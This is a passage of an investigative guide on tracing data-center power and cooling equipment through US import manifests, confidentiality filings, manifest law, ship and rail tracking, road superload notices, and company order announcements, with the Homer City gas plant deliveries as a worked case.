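The table gives shares of value, and a ton of computer chips is worth far more than a ton of transformers. It therefore understates how well sea records cover heavy equipment and overstates how well they cover AI chips. Nearly all large transformers and heavy-duty turbines from Japan or Germany come by ship, even though 40% of German imports by value arrive by air. Flaaen and colleagues chose furniture for a detailed case study partly because it is too bulky to send by air, and they avoided semiconductors because those are often flown.

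A buyer who needs an aeroderivative turbine quickly can fly in the engine while the generator and enclosure follow by sea. Finding a record of the generator but not the engine therefore doesn't necessarily mean the engine is missing.

Mexico is the largest gap in import records for data-center equipment, because its factories supply transformers and chillers as well as servers. When a truck from Monterrey crosses into Texas, the carrier gives customs an electronic manifest, but customs does not release it. A state road permit may reveal a transformer heavy enough to need one. A truckload of switchgear will probably leave no public trace.

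Records from the other side of the border can help. At the time of the Federal Reserve study, Panjiva's subscribers could see Mexico's imports and exports, but not Canada's. Before relying on Mexican records, the tracker should ask the reseller whether they include road and rail shipments. If they cover only ships, a search that finds nothing can't rule out a delivery by land.

Cargo from Asia can also enter through this gap. If a transformer lands at a Canadian port and continues to Ohio by train, the public US records may contain nothing about it.

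### Importers who hide their names

An importer can have customs hide its name by sending a certification by post, email or online form. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require the importer to show that disclosure would hurt its business. The importer should apply for each two-year renewal at least 60 days before the current certification expires.

The importer can also ask customs to hide the names of all its foreign suppliers, but the suppliers have no such right for goods entering the United States. A Chinese transformer maker's name may therefore be missing from the records of its sales to one American customer but visible in those of its sales to another.

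Flaaen and colleagues counted how often names were missing from Panjiva's import records, mainly because of these requests.

| Year | Records without a shipper's identity | Records without a consignee's identity |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 20% | 17% |
| 2011 | 35% | 35% |
| 2015 | 24% | 8% |
| 2018 | 33% | 14% |
| 2021 | 34% | 17% |

In 2021 about one record in six had no consignee and one in three had no shipper. The request covers a company name, so a site that imports under one name will tend to be either almost entirely visible or almost entirely hidden, rather than missing one shipment in six. The share of records with missing names could also be much higher or lower for data-center owners than for all importers, which include grocers and furniture stores.

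Some companies let their confidentiality requests lapse. Walmart's monthly shipments in Panjiva are close to zero for most of the period from 2007 to 2021, but they jump in 2007, in 2012 and at several points after 2017. Flaaen and colleagues think its requests briefly expired. When a request expires, new shipments become visible but older ones stay hidden. A search for a company that seems to import nothing is therefore worth repeating every few months.

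An import record still describes the cargo when the names are hidden. Customs deletes the names and addresses of the shipper, consignee and notify party, and any shipping marks that would reveal them. The other fields remain, including the ship, the ports, the arrival date, the description of the goods and the weight, which is almost never missing.

Suppose the buyer of the 154,000-kilogram transformer from Ulsan had hidden both its own name and the maker's. A search for heavy single pieces with "transformer" in the description would still find the landing at Houston. The port of loading would suggest HD Hyundai Electric as the maker, since its main plant is in Ulsan. The buyer's name would be harder to recover, but the tracker could still look for a matching load on the roads out of Houston.

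The Treasury Secretary can also withhold the details of a particular shipment if releasing them is likely to threaten injury or property damage, and classified information stays secret. A 2024 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, requires the government to remove personal information such as passport numbers, but this should make little difference to searches for companies.

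Accredited journalists have somewhat better access than the public. The regulation lets them examine the manifests and copy a hidden name, but they may not publish it while the importer's certification is in force. A newspaper could still use the name as a lead to confirm elsewhere.

Export records are less open than import records. For goods leaving the United States by ship, the regulation allows publication of the shipper, the general type of cargo, the weight and the destination, but not the consignee. Someone using US records to trace an American turbine to a data center in the Persian Gulf can therefore learn which country it went to, but not who bought it. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) proposed that carriers send it export manifests electronically before a ship departs. The proposal, CBP's *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* (2026), would also amend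 the part of the regulations that contains the disclosure rules.

### Where the buyer's name disappears

A buyer's name can be missing even if nobody has asked customs to hide it. An invented shipment shows how this happens.

Cedar Fork Compute LLC is building a data center in Ohio. It hires a contractor, Maddox Electric, which orders six crates of switchgear from Namsan Switchgear in South Korea. Namsan delivers the crates to a freight forwarder, Tern Forwarding. The crates don't fill a container, so Tern adds eight pallets of pump parts for an unrelated importer, Lakeside Pumps, which makes the load a consolidated shipment. Tern issues a house bill to each customer, and the shipping line issues Tern one master bill for the full container.

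| Document | Shipper | Consignee | Goods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill 1 | Namsan Switchgear | Maddox Electric | 6 crates of switchgear | 9,600 kg |
| House bill 2 | A pump maker | Lakeside Pumps | 8 pallets of pump parts | 7,400 kg |
| Master bill | Tern Forwarding, Busan | Tern Forwarding, Chicago | 14 packages, "consolidated cargo" | 17,000 kg |

Cedar Fork's name is on none of these documents. It dropped out when the contractor placed the order, before the goods left the factory. A search for Maddox would still find the first house bill. If Maddox had hidden its name and its suppliers' names, that bill would show only six crates of switchgear weighing 9,600 kilograms.

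The master bill omits more. It lists Tern as both shipper and consignee and doesn't mention switchgear. Searching for its container number should bring up the two house bills, but the tracker then has to decide which goods are for the site. The pump parts are unrelated to Cedar Fork, though they look plausible because data centers use many pumps.

After the container lands at Long Beach, Tern takes it to a warehouse near Chicago, unpacks it and hires a truck for the six crates. The site's address appears in Tern's delivery instructions, a private document between Tern, the trucker and Maddox.

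Forwarders very often appear as consignees. Flaaen and colleagues list the ten largest US consignees of 2020, and seven are freight or logistics companies (their text says eight). Those seven received 12% of all containers by volume, and Expeditors International alone received 5%. Forwarders' full share must be larger, because the list leaves out smaller ones. But these figures measure only containers, so they don't show how often a forwarder is the consignee for a large transformer.

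The manufacturer can also be the consignee. Some contracts require the maker to deliver the machine to the customer's site with duties paid, so its American subsidiary imports it. Some of Siemens Energy's thousands of US import records are of this kind. A bill may then name Siemens Energy as both shipper and consignee and leave out the customer. An order number or project name in the shipping marks is most likely to identify the customer. If the marks include neither, the tracker can compare the landing date and weight with what the maker and the developer have announced.

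### Equipment made in the country of use

A machine that never crosses a border has no import record, public or secret. For American sites, this gap is probably largest for heavy-duty turbines, because GE Vernova builds its machines in South Carolina. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary that makes smaller turbines, has its main factory in San Diego. Chillers are also made domestically. Trane, for example, has chiller plants in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and Pueblo, Colorado. Servers are the exception, since the United States imports nearly all of them.

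Domestic factories import some of their parts. A transformer plant may buy bushings, electrical steel and tap changers (switches that adjust the voltage) from abroad. Bills of lading for these parts can show that the plant is getting busier, but not which customers it is busier for, because it serves utilities, wind farms and data centers from the same stock of parts. Hunterbrook had the same problem with Weichai's engines.

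The August 2026 executive order on foreign grid equipment could enlarge this gap. If the Energy Department's rules turn out to cover data centers, visibility will depend on who replaces the restricted supplier:

- A South Korean or Japanese maker would still send its transformers by sea. The name of the shipper on the bill would change, and the tracker would lose almost nothing.
- A Mexican factory would probably send them by truck or train, so the public US record would disappear, though customs would still have one.
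- An American factory would leave no import record of the finished transformer, only records of some of its parts.

Korean makers are obvious replacements, so much of this trade should stay visible in import records. The change would also be slow, because at the average wait of 128 weeks, a transformer ordered in August 2026 would arrive in early 2029. The effect on Chinese units could come sooner, because their waits are shorter and the rules might block equipment already on order.

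The order also gives buyers of Chinese equipment a stronger reason to hide their names. xAI's affiliate had not hidden its name when Oligarch Watch found its eight shipments. Another company in the same position could file a certification in an afternoon to conceal its name and, if it asked, its supplier's. The record would then show only a heavy transformer from an Asian port.

### Why the law covers only ships

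The limit to ships is partly an accident of drafting. The Tariff Act of 1930 required every arriving vessel to carry a manifest, and it defined "vessel" to exclude aircraft. When Congress opened manifests to the public in 1984, it opened only those that the 1930 law required, which were ships' manifests.

In July 1996 Congress extended disclosure to aircraft manifests as part of a law against counterfeit goods, and the relevant phrase became "such vessel or aircraft manifest". Three months later, a law of technical corrections ordered that "such manifest" be replaced with "a vessel manifest", but those two words no longer appeared together in the clause. The clause in the U.S. Code now reads "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest," with an editors' footnote saying that the repetition is in the original.

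Two of the largest resellers tried to use this wording to get access to the air records. ImportGenius asked customs in January 2015 for seven months of aircraft manifests, and customs refused. Panjiva made a similar request in 2017 for five days of manifests. The companies sued that October, lost in a New York district court in 2018 and appealed to the Second Circuit, which decided the case in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020).

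The companies argued that the text plainly includes aircraft. The list of items open to the public still mentions aircraft and airports, and under the government's reading those words would have no effect. The companies also argued that courts should not assume Congress repeals a law by implication.

The government relied on a Senate committee report, which explained that the October amendment was meant to clarify that the clause covers only ship manifests. The government also pointed out that the companies' reading would leave the amendment with no effect.

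The Second Circuit found that each side's reading left some words without a purpose, so the rule against such readings could not settle the case. It gave most weight to the committee report. In its view, Congress added aircraft in July and deliberately removed them in October, but worded the change badly. A federal court in Minnesota had read the same clause the other way in 2018, but the Second Circuit disagreed. Customs still releases only ship manifests.

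### The campaign to open the other manifests

The U.S. Senate's *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025* would require a manifest for every vehicle and aircraft arriving in the United States and open those manifests to the public on the same terms as ships' manifests. Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse and Catherine Cortez Masto, both Democrats, introduced the bill in April 2025, and Representative David Schweikert introduced a House version a day later, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025 (H.R.2653 & S.1259)*.

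Two smaller changes in the bill would also matter to a tracker. The bill adds the tariff code to the list of public items for ships and other modes of transport. It also lists the country of origin separately from the last country the goods passed through, which would help with cargo that changes ships on the way. However, the bill makes these items public only "when included" in a manifest. Sea manifests don't currently require a tariff code, so customs might have to start requiring one before the public saw any benefit.

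Supporters of disclosing air cargo manifests stress law enforcement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says investigators used manifest data to trace $14.4 million of American aircraft parts to sanctioned Russian airlines. The parts had gone by sea, and if they had gone by air, according to FDD's *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026), investigators would have had almost nothing to work with. In his office's *Schweikert leads legislation targeting fentanyl and foreign evasion* (2025), Rep. David Schweikert makes a similar case about fentanyl and goods made with forced labor. FDD adds that carriers already send air manifest data to customs, so disclosure would not require new collection.

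FDD is also not quite right to present the bill as the repair of a drafting error from 1996. The court did find an error in the wording of the October law, but it concluded that Congress had intended to remove aircraft.

The railroads are the most vocal opponents. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) argues that trains carry military equipment and hazardous materials over the same tracks at regular times, and that public manifests would expose those patterns. Its other main concern is theft. According to AAR's *Railroads Oppose the Manifest Modernization Act* (2026), more than 75,000 thefts from railroads in 2025 caused over $200 million in losses. One major railroad reported that criminal groups buy manifests from data brokers and use them to pick out individual railcars.

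That report shows that manifests are useful to thieves, but also that thieves can get them under the present rules, which weakens the case for keeping them from everyone else. The two sides also disagree about how access would work. AAR expects the data to be free to all, while FDD expects subscriptions for verified users, which is how it says the present system for ships works.

The theft argument has some force for AI equipment. At the server cost given in the first section, a rack is worth more than $3 million, and a full truck of about 14 racks is worth around $50 million. If truck manifests were published as slowly as ship manifests, most trucks would have unloaded long before a thief could read the manifests. But a record of past loads would reveal which factory, border crossing and carrier a company normally uses.

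The bill's best chance of passing in 2026 was as part of the annual defense authorization act. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In August, FDD reported that the Senate manager's package, a bundle of amendments that Senate leaders negotiate before debate, included a version of the manifest bill as Section 6031. AAR's *FY27 NDAA Railroad Priorities* (2026) lists the measure among those the railroads want to keep out of the act.

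The final text was apparently still open on November 11, when air-freight forwarders were asking Congress to add a separate measure against cargo theft, according to The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges Congress to pass cargo theft bill* (2026). A tracker should therefore assume that air, truck and rail manifests are closed, and check the final act for Section 6031 or similar language. Even if that language passes, importers will keep the right to hide their names, and records will still list forwarders and contractors in place of the real buyer.

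### What customs knows

Customs receives a manifest for cargo arriving by any mode. For rail, according to AAR, the manifest includes the consignee, a description of the cargo and its arrival details, and customs scans every railcar that crosses the border. The importer separately files an entry, normally within 15 days of arrival, which customs uses to determine the value, tariff class and duty. For sea cargo, customs also has a security filing that names the ship-to party. An official looking for transformers bound for a data center would start with far better data than any outsider.

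CBP's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (September 2026) describes several weaknesses in the data and lists 64 questions for the public about possible new rules. One weakness is the code that importers use to identify the maker or shipper. They derive it from the company's name and address, so two companies can end up with the same code, and a company that moves can get a new one. The code may also arrive too late to be useful. Since 2022 CBP has been testing commercial company identifiers as a replacement, but participation is voluntary.

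CBP also asks in the notice whether it should require importers to identify the party that will ultimately receive the goods, who may not be the consignee that takes custody on arrival. In the invented shipment, the final recipient could be Cedar Fork. The question suggests that customs often can't tell who the final recipient is, and the ship-to party on a sea shipment may only be a warehouse like Tern's.

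Another idea in the notice is a product identifier for each shipment, such as a model number. An official could use it to distinguish a chiller for a hospital from a model that a particular data center uses. A third idea is to collect the documents that the exporter gave to customs in its own country. A mismatch in weight, value or description between these and the import documents could reveal a false declaration.

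None of this is in force. The notice precedes a formal proposal, and comments were due by December 1, 2026, according to *CBP Seeks Comment on ANPRM Regarding New Requirements to Provide Greater Visibility* (Bergeson, 2026). New data would not necessarily become public, because the law opens only specified items from ship manifests.

Researchers have also considered how such data could help check compliance with an international agreement on AI, under which countries might promise not to build unauthorized data centers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list customs data analysis as one of ten verification methods and group it with satellite images and financial intelligence, which need little or no access to the suspected country. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring the supply chain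 for AI chips so that nobody can build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

Customs data seem better suited to tracing chips than the rest of a data center's equipment. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and most countries have to import them, so inspectors can check the exporting country's records, which the importing country doesn't control. Transformers and chillers come from many countries and have many other uses. China makes both in large numbers, so a site there could equip its substation and cooling yard without importing either. Forwarders and shell companies would also make shipments harder to trace, though inspectors with legal powers could ask a forwarder where it sent the goods.

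The table compares public and government access for a US site. The last column assumes that the importer and carrier have filed honestly.

| Channel | What the public sees | What US customs sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, buyer named on the bill | Buyer, shipper, goods, weight, ports and date | The same, plus value, tariff code and ship-to party |
| Sea, importer has hidden its name | Goods, weight, ports and date; sometimes the shipper | The full record, including the names |
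| Sea, forwarder, contractor or maker as consignee | That company's name, goods, weight, ports and date | The importer and ship-to party, but not always the final user |
| Air | No shipment records | Manifest and import entry |
| Truck from Mexico or Canada | No US shipment records; possibly Mexican export data or a road permit | Manifest and import entry |
| Train from Mexico or Canada | No US shipment records; possibly Mexican export data | Manifest, import entry and a scan of the railcar |
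| Made in the United States | No import record of the machine; possibly records of imported parts or a road permit | Import records of foreign parts only |

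## Following oversize loads by water, rail and road

A transformer made in Virginia for a site in Ohio leaves no import record, and if one arrives by sea, the importer can keep its name out of the import record. Either transformer still has to travel to the site, and the ships, railcars and trailers that carry 200-ton machines are rare enough to attract attention. A superload also holds up traffic, so the state often publishes the date and route in advance.

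| Mode | What the public can see | Where to look | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean ship | Position, speed and port calls | Ship-tracking websites, port schedules | The cargo |
| Barge | Position of the towboat, waits at locks | Ship-tracking websites, Army Corps of Engineers lock reports | The cargo and the final dock |
| Train | Photographs and videos of unusual railcars | Rail enthusiasts' forums and social media | The destination |
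| Truck | Size, weight, route, dates and often the destination | State traffic notices, haulers' social media, local news, permit files | Exactly what the load is and who will use it |

### Ships and barges

Most large commercial ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions. Websites such as MarineTraffic and VesselFinder collect these signals and show current positions for free, but usually charge for older tracks. Marine Cadastre, a federal site, offers years of past positions in US waters for free.

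AIS signals don't identify the cargo, so they are most useful alongside a bill of lading. The track of the ship named on the bill shows when it actually docked and where else it stopped. Without a bill, a researcher can start from the factory. Few ships have cranes that can lift a 200-ton machine, so a heavy-lift ship that stopped near the factory and then at an American port is a reasonable candidate, though it could be carrying wind-turbine parts instead. Crews also enter the ship's draft, but one such machine lowers a heavy-lift ship by only about 10 centimeters, too little to confirm that it is aboard.

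Ports publish berth schedules, and many publicize unusual cargo in newsletters and social media posts. Some buyers also publicize their deliveries, as Fermi America did when its turbines arrived at Houston.

A barge has no engine and normally no AIS transmitter, so researchers track the towboat that pushes it. The Army Corps of Engineers runs most of the country's river locks and posts the names of boats waiting at them.

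Barges can carry heavy cargo far inland. The Homer City Energy Campus, a gas power plant under construction in western Pennsylvania with data centers planned beside it, received equipment this way in 2026. According to *Superload Delivery Delayed by One Day* (2026) by the local radio station WDAD, turbine components traveled from GE Vernova's factory in Belfort, France, across the Atlantic to Mobile, Alabama, then along the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway and the Mississippi, Ohio and Allegheny rivers. Boats on the waterway reach the Ohio by the Tennessee River, not the Mississippi, so either the station made a mistake or some barges took another route.

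The trip from Mobile is about 1,600 miles by river and would take 13 days at five miles an hour without stopping. Locks and waiting could add another week. Import records take 10 to 14 days to become reasonably complete, so a tracker who found the cargo in the records for Mobile would have had roughly a week's notice before it reached Pennsylvania.

Domestic makers may also supply equipment built abroad, as GE Vernova did with the French-built turbines for Homer City. A tracker who assumed that the turbines would come from the company's South Carolina factory would not have searched import records for them.

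### Trains

Railroads know where each car is but tell only their customers. The public mostly has to rely on rail enthusiasts, who photograph unusual cars and post the pictures online. The letters and number painted on a car's side identify it, so a tracker can tell whether two photographs show the same car.

Progressive Railroading's *NS sees heavy-duty business opportunities in renewable energy industry, AI data centers* (2026) describes how Norfolk Southern, a large eastern railroad, moves such cargo. The railroad calls a shipment "dimensional" or "high-wide" if it is too wide or tall for a standard car or weighs more than 286,000 pounds. Its staff map the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and check that the load will clear every obstacle. Some loads travel in a train of their own, and some need a roundabout route, so someone watching the shortest line between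 factory and site may miss them. For one shipment of wind-turbine parts, North Carolina road crews temporarily removed highway signs beside the track, and a local paper might report work like this.

A transformer on a railcar is weak evidence of a data center. Norfolk Southern's transformer shipments rose about 30% in the year before January 2026, but the executive who gave that figure attributed the demand to old grid equipment, clean energy and electric cars as well as data centers. The railroad serves Hitachi Energy's transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia. A photograph of a loaded car leaving that plant would identify the maker, but the plant's customers include utilities. To find the destination, an observer would have to see the car farther along the line, or the truck that carries the transformer on from the railroad.

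### Road permits and traffic notices

A truck heavier than 80,000 pounds generally needs a permit to use American highways, and each state decides when a load counts as a superload. In Pennsylvania, a superload is a vehicle and its load that together exceed 201,000 pounds, 160 feet in length or 16 feet in width.

A permit file usually lists the hauler's name, a description of the load, its dimensions, axle weights, the route and the dates. Outsiders normally have to request the file under the state's public records law. That can take weeks, and the state may refuse the request or black out the route.

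Records requests are therefore too slow for following a truck, but they can reveal a project early. Willie Sanford is an engineer at Edwards Moving and Rigging, the Kentucky company hauling the Homer City equipment. He said in *Engineer explains how months-long data center delivery could impact traffic* (2026), from the Pittsburgh television station WPXI, that Edwards had spent seven or eight months working with outside bridge engineers and the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) to design trailers the bridges could bear. Sanford spoke in early September, so PennDOT probably had documents about these loads by February, long before the first truck moved.

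The transport department's traffic notices are the best official source on current moves. PennDOT's district offices publish them as press releases, and anyone can subscribe. PennDOT's *Slow-Moving Superload Set to Move Through Area* comes from the district that includes Armstrong and Indiana counties, the two ends of the Homer City route. The notice also refers drivers to 511PA, a free service with more than 1,000 traffic cameras, where someone tracking a load might see it pass. Edwards posts its travel plans on Facebook, and much of the local coverage of Homer City repeats those posts.

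### The Homer City deliveries

A coal-fired power station once stood at Homer City. GE Vernova's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit announce country’s largest natural gas-powered data center* (April 2025) set out a plan for seven gas turbines and up to 4.5 GW of generation, with the first turbines arriving in 2026. According to an air-permit memo from the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (2025), the turbines are GE Vernova's 7HA.02 model in a combined-cycle plant, which uses their exhaust heat to make steam and generate more power.

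The first superload left the Armstrong Terminal, a river dock at Schenley in Armstrong County, on September 16, 2026. It followed Route 66 through Leechburg and Apollo to Delmont, turned east on Route 22 and stopped near the Indiana County line, where the crew was to add equipment for the next stretch. It reached Blairsville around midnight and left for the plant the next morning.

According to WPXI's *Mega load trucks expected to disrupt traffic begin traveling on Wednesday* (2026), the truck was to cross the Conemaugh River in the evening, with the bridge closed to eastbound traffic. Its top speed was 15 miles an hour, and state police were to drive ahead of it to look for hazards and behind it to report damage. Crews lifted power lines and traffic signals out of the way. People waited more than an hour beside Route 66 to see the truck, so there are probably many photographs of it.

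The destination was public from the start. It was harder to tell what each truck carried and whether the deliveries were on schedule.

### Working out what the trucks carried

The reported weights should be read with care. WPXI's *Onlookers gather in Delmont to watch first massive superload truck pass through* (2026) described a truck carrying more than 380 tons of equipment. WDAD's *Homer City Generation “Superload” to Start Wednesday Morning* (2026) gave a weight of up to 381 tons and a length of 205 feet, which is clearly the length of the whole vehicle. Sanford said the cargo weighed "238,000 up to 440,000," without giving a unit.

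If Sanford meant kilograms, the heaviest cargo would weigh 485 US tons, more than the 381 tons reported for the loaded truck. If he meant pounds, the cargo weighs 119 to 220 tons. The heaviest load would then leave about 160 tons for the trailer and the trucks that move it, which is plausible for a trailer of this size. The 381 tons therefore almost certainly include the vehicle, and using that figure for the machine alone would overstate its weight by about 70%.

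The descriptions of the cargo also conflict. WDAD first reported turbine components from Belfort. Four days later, the station reported in *No Problems Reported with Superload After First Day of Travel* (2026) that Edwards was moving "15 heat recovery steam generators," the boilers that make steam from turbine exhaust. A combined-cycle plant normally has one for each gas turbine, so Homer City should need seven. A complete boiler for a turbine this large is also several stories tall, too tall for a load 17 feet high. Most likely, the 15 pieces are sections of boilers, and other trucks carry turbine components.

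CPV Three Rivers in Illinois uses the same turbine model, and GE Vernova lists a gas turbine, a steam turbine and a generator for each of its two generating blocks. If Homer City has seven such blocks, these machines would account for 21 of the 53 truckloads WDAD reported, leaving 32 for boiler sections, transformers and other parts. The real split could be quite different, since several gas turbines can share one steam turbine and a large machine can travel in more than one piece. But the plant must have steam turbines, because seven gas turbines would supply only 3.15 GW of the planned 4.5 GW, even at 450 MW each, the top of the usual range.

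Later reports confirm part of this. The first gas turbine was on its foundation by October 22, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). Gough (2026) reports in *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* that the first two turbines arrived by water and road. At least one of the loads in the first five weeks was therefore very likely a gas turbine, or the main part of one. The reports don't show which load it was, but a photograph of the load might.

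This equipment is for the power plant, so WPXI's label "data center deliveries" is misleading. In October, the county was still reviewing Amazon's plan for 36 data centers next door, so the turbines are no evidence of when computers will arrive.

### Comparing planned and actual dates

In WDAD's *More Information Released on Deliveries to Be Made* (2026), the schedule has three phases. The table compares it with later reports.

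| Step | Plan on September 2 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| First truck leaves the dock | September 14 | September 16 |
| Phase one ends, after 20 pieces | October 16 | Trucks still running on October 28, with dates scheduled through November 5 |
| Phase two starts | November 5 | The added dates filled the gap before it |
| Phase three starts | January 4, 2027 | Still to come |

The first truck left two days late because Edwards wanted more time to refine the route and check that the permits were ready. That is a short delay for a move of this kind. Edwards also hauled a load to the Moxie power plant in eastern Pennsylvania some years ago, and the local news site Columbia Scanner reported that the trip took six nights instead of the planned five.

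The pace after that is more informative. The plan called for 20 pieces in 25 working days, or four a week. WDAD's *PennDOT Announces Details on Second “Superload” for Homer City Generation* (2026) gave September 21 and 22 as the dates of the second trip, and its *Third Superload Delivery Continues Today* (2026) gave September 30 as the expected end of the third. That makes three superloads in the first 13 working days, compared with about ten pieces under the plan. The shortfall was probably smaller, because PennDOT had said that smaller loads would also make single-day trips along the route. These may count toward the 20 pieces even though WDAD didn't number them.

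On October 19, three days after phase one was due to end, WDAD's *Superload Deliveries Resume Today* (2026) reported that trucks would run every weekday for two more weeks and then from November 2 to 5. If all those trips belong to phase one, it took 39 working days instead of 25. But the station called them the "next round," so Edwards may have started part of phase two early. A count of the pieces delivered would settle the question, but it is difficult to make.

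On October 21, for example, WDAD's *Two Superloads on the Road Today for Homer City Energy Campus* (2026) described one truck finishing a trip from the day before and a smaller load starting from the dock. The first truck may have been the one due to leave on October 19, running a day late, or another that left on October 20. On October 26, one of the two convoys was an empty trailer returning to the dock, according to WDAD's *Two Runs for Homer City Generation Will Be Made Today* (2026). Two days later, WDAD's *Edwards Moving and Rigging Announces Two Deliveries to HC Energy Campus Today* (2026) again included the second half of a trip begun the day before.

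Three loads were due to arrive in three days, a small one on October 26 and a large one and a lighter one on October 28. A tracker who added up the loads in these October 26 and 28 reports would get four, or five if a separate report covered October 27. Even three loads in three days is a much faster rate than in September, so a forecast based on the first two weeks would have been too pessimistic.

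Turbines are easier to count once they are on their foundations. The company said on November 17 that two of the seven were in place, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026). That was 62 days after the first truck left the dock. At the same rate, all seven would be in place in late April 2027, though the holiday break could delay the work and crews could finish sooner as they gain practice.

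The company aims to produce its first power in early 2028, more than a year after these deliveries, and could easily make up a three-week delay in phase one during that time. The plant also needs a new six-mile gas pipeline, and a late pipeline would delay first power even if every turbine arrived on time.

### A transformer with no stated route or user

On Saturday, August 29, 2026, the Maryland State Highway Administration announced that a transformer weighing 560,500 pounds would travel through Baltimore and Harford counties on Monday night. Clark (2026), in *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*, reports that officials did not give its route or arrival time. The article doesn't name the transformer's owner, maker or destination.

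The weight alone is enough to identify a large power transformer. If the 280 tons covers only the transformer, it falls between the weights of the 300 MVA and 750 MVA units in the Energy Department's table of typical sizes, which suggests a rating of about 500 MVA. If it includes the trailer, and the cargo makes up the same share of the total as in the heaviest Homer City load, the transformer weighs about 160 tons and its rating could be a little under 300 MVA. Both ratings are probably underestimates, because the table gives installed weights, not shipping weights.

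A unit in that range could supply a data center with a few hundred megawatts of IT power, but ordinary utility substations and power plants use transformers of the same size. The announcement is therefore no particular reason to suspect a data center.

| Question | What the announcement supports | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A large power transformer, probably of several hundred MVA | A photograph showing the maker's name or rating plate |
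| Where did it come from? | Unknown; the port of Baltimore and an American factory are both possible | Sea import records for a single piece of up to 254,000 kilograms |
| Where is it going? | Unknown, and possibly outside both counties | Residents' posts from that night; notices in neighboring counties and in Pennsylvania |
| Who will use it? | Unknown | The permit file; utility filings and building permits near the last sighting |
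| When will it be in service? | Unknown | Later images of the substation where it ends up |

Clark's article doesn't say why officials withheld the route, but the likely reason is security. A large transformer can take more than two years to replace. It also moves slowly and may stand beside a road overnight, so it is an easy target for anyone who knows where it will be. Publishing the route would also attract spectators. PennDOT released far more detail about Homer City, presumably because it had to close roads and detour daytime traffic.

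A tracker should take the same risk seriously and not publish a load's position until it has arrived. The delay barely affects estimates of a site's progress, because they don't depend on live locations.

### Using local news

Small local outlets are often the best source on these moves, but they use different terms for them. Useful search terms include "superload," "super load," "mega load," "oversize load," "heavy haul" and "rolling slowdown," together with the county or road number. The hauler's name often works better, because it varies less between reports. Searches that include "data center" miss many reports, since most of WDAD's coverage of Homer City refers only to a power plant or energy campus.

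The tracker should have one row for each load that leaves the dock or factory, however many articles mention it. Each row should list the departure and arrival dates, the hauler, the origin and destination, the dimensions, the weight, and whether that weight includes the vehicle. It should also include a quoted description of the cargo and the source of that description. For weight, a permit is a better source than an engineer who designed the trailer, and the engineer is a better source than a reporter at the roadside.

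An article's publication date can be misleading. *Massive superload trucks to travel through 3 Western Pennsylvania counties* (Shannon, 2026) is dated October 15 but describes a September 29 trip as upcoming. The text is evidently an older PennDOT notice, and software that used the publication date as the travel date would put the trip more than two weeks late. Notices also describe plans, and the 12 additional travel dates in this one were all tentative, so a tracker shouldn't record them as deliveries until someone reports that the trucks moved.

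Place names need checking too. WDAD put the Schenley dock in Allegheny County in one report, and in another it said the route began at Sewickley, which is on a different river on the other side of Pittsburgh.

A picture published with an article about a delivery may not show the actual load. The image with Clark's article about the Maryland transformer is labeled "News Graphic," and its hidden description specifies a "realistic, cinematic photojournalism" style, which reads like an instruction to an image generator. The number of axles in that picture is therefore not evidence about the real trailer.

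Many superloads are unrelated to data centers, even on roads that also carry data-center equipment. Panizzi, in *Massive steel transport expected to slow traffic on Western Pa. roads*, describes a steel cone 136 feet long and nearly 28 feet wide that was to pass through Indiana County on its way to the Ohio line. PennDOT's *District 9* (2026) announced a week of superloads carrying wind-turbine blades and housings from a Maryland facility. A tracker who knew only the size and the county could have linked either shipment to the wrong project.

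## Reading orders and delivery statements from makers and buyers

Buyers often wait years for a transformer or turbine, and company statements come long before it ships. A maker may announce an order two years before shipment, and a developer may announce turbines before it has a site. But words such as "secured," "award" and "delivery" can refer to almost any stage from a letter of intent to a running generator.

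### From a letter of intent to first power

| Stage | Typical wording | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | "Memorandum of understanding," "frame agreement," "up to" | The parties have agreed on terms for a possible purchase and can usually walk away |
| Reserved factory slot | "Slot reservation," "reserved capacity" | The buyer has normally paid a fee that it may lose by withdrawing |
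| Firm order | "Purchase order," "booked," "added to backlog" | The buyer must pay for the machine or owes a cancellation charge |
| Factory completion | "Passed factory acceptance test," "ready to ship" | The machine exists but could still go to another customer |
| Shipment | "Shipped," "left the factory" | The machine is in transit, perhaps to a storage yard |
| Arrival at port | "Landed," "received at the Port of …" | The machine is in the country |
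| Arrival at site | "On site," "delivered to site" | The buyer can start installing it |
| Installation | "Set on its foundation," "mechanically complete" | The machine is in place but has not necessarily run |
| First power | "First fire," "synchronized," "energized" | The machine has started or is connected; full output may take months more |

Companies can announce equipment deals before placing an order. Enerdata's *Venture Global signs deal for 11.5 GW of gas-fired power units* (2026) describes frame agreements that Venture Global, a liquefied natural gas exporter, signed with GE Vernova and Baker Hughes for up to 16 units of 720 MW each. Their combined 11.5 GW is almost as much as all the US data-center capacity planned for 2026. The agreements allow Venture Global to sign reservation agreements later, so it had not yet reserved factory slots or ordered the machines.

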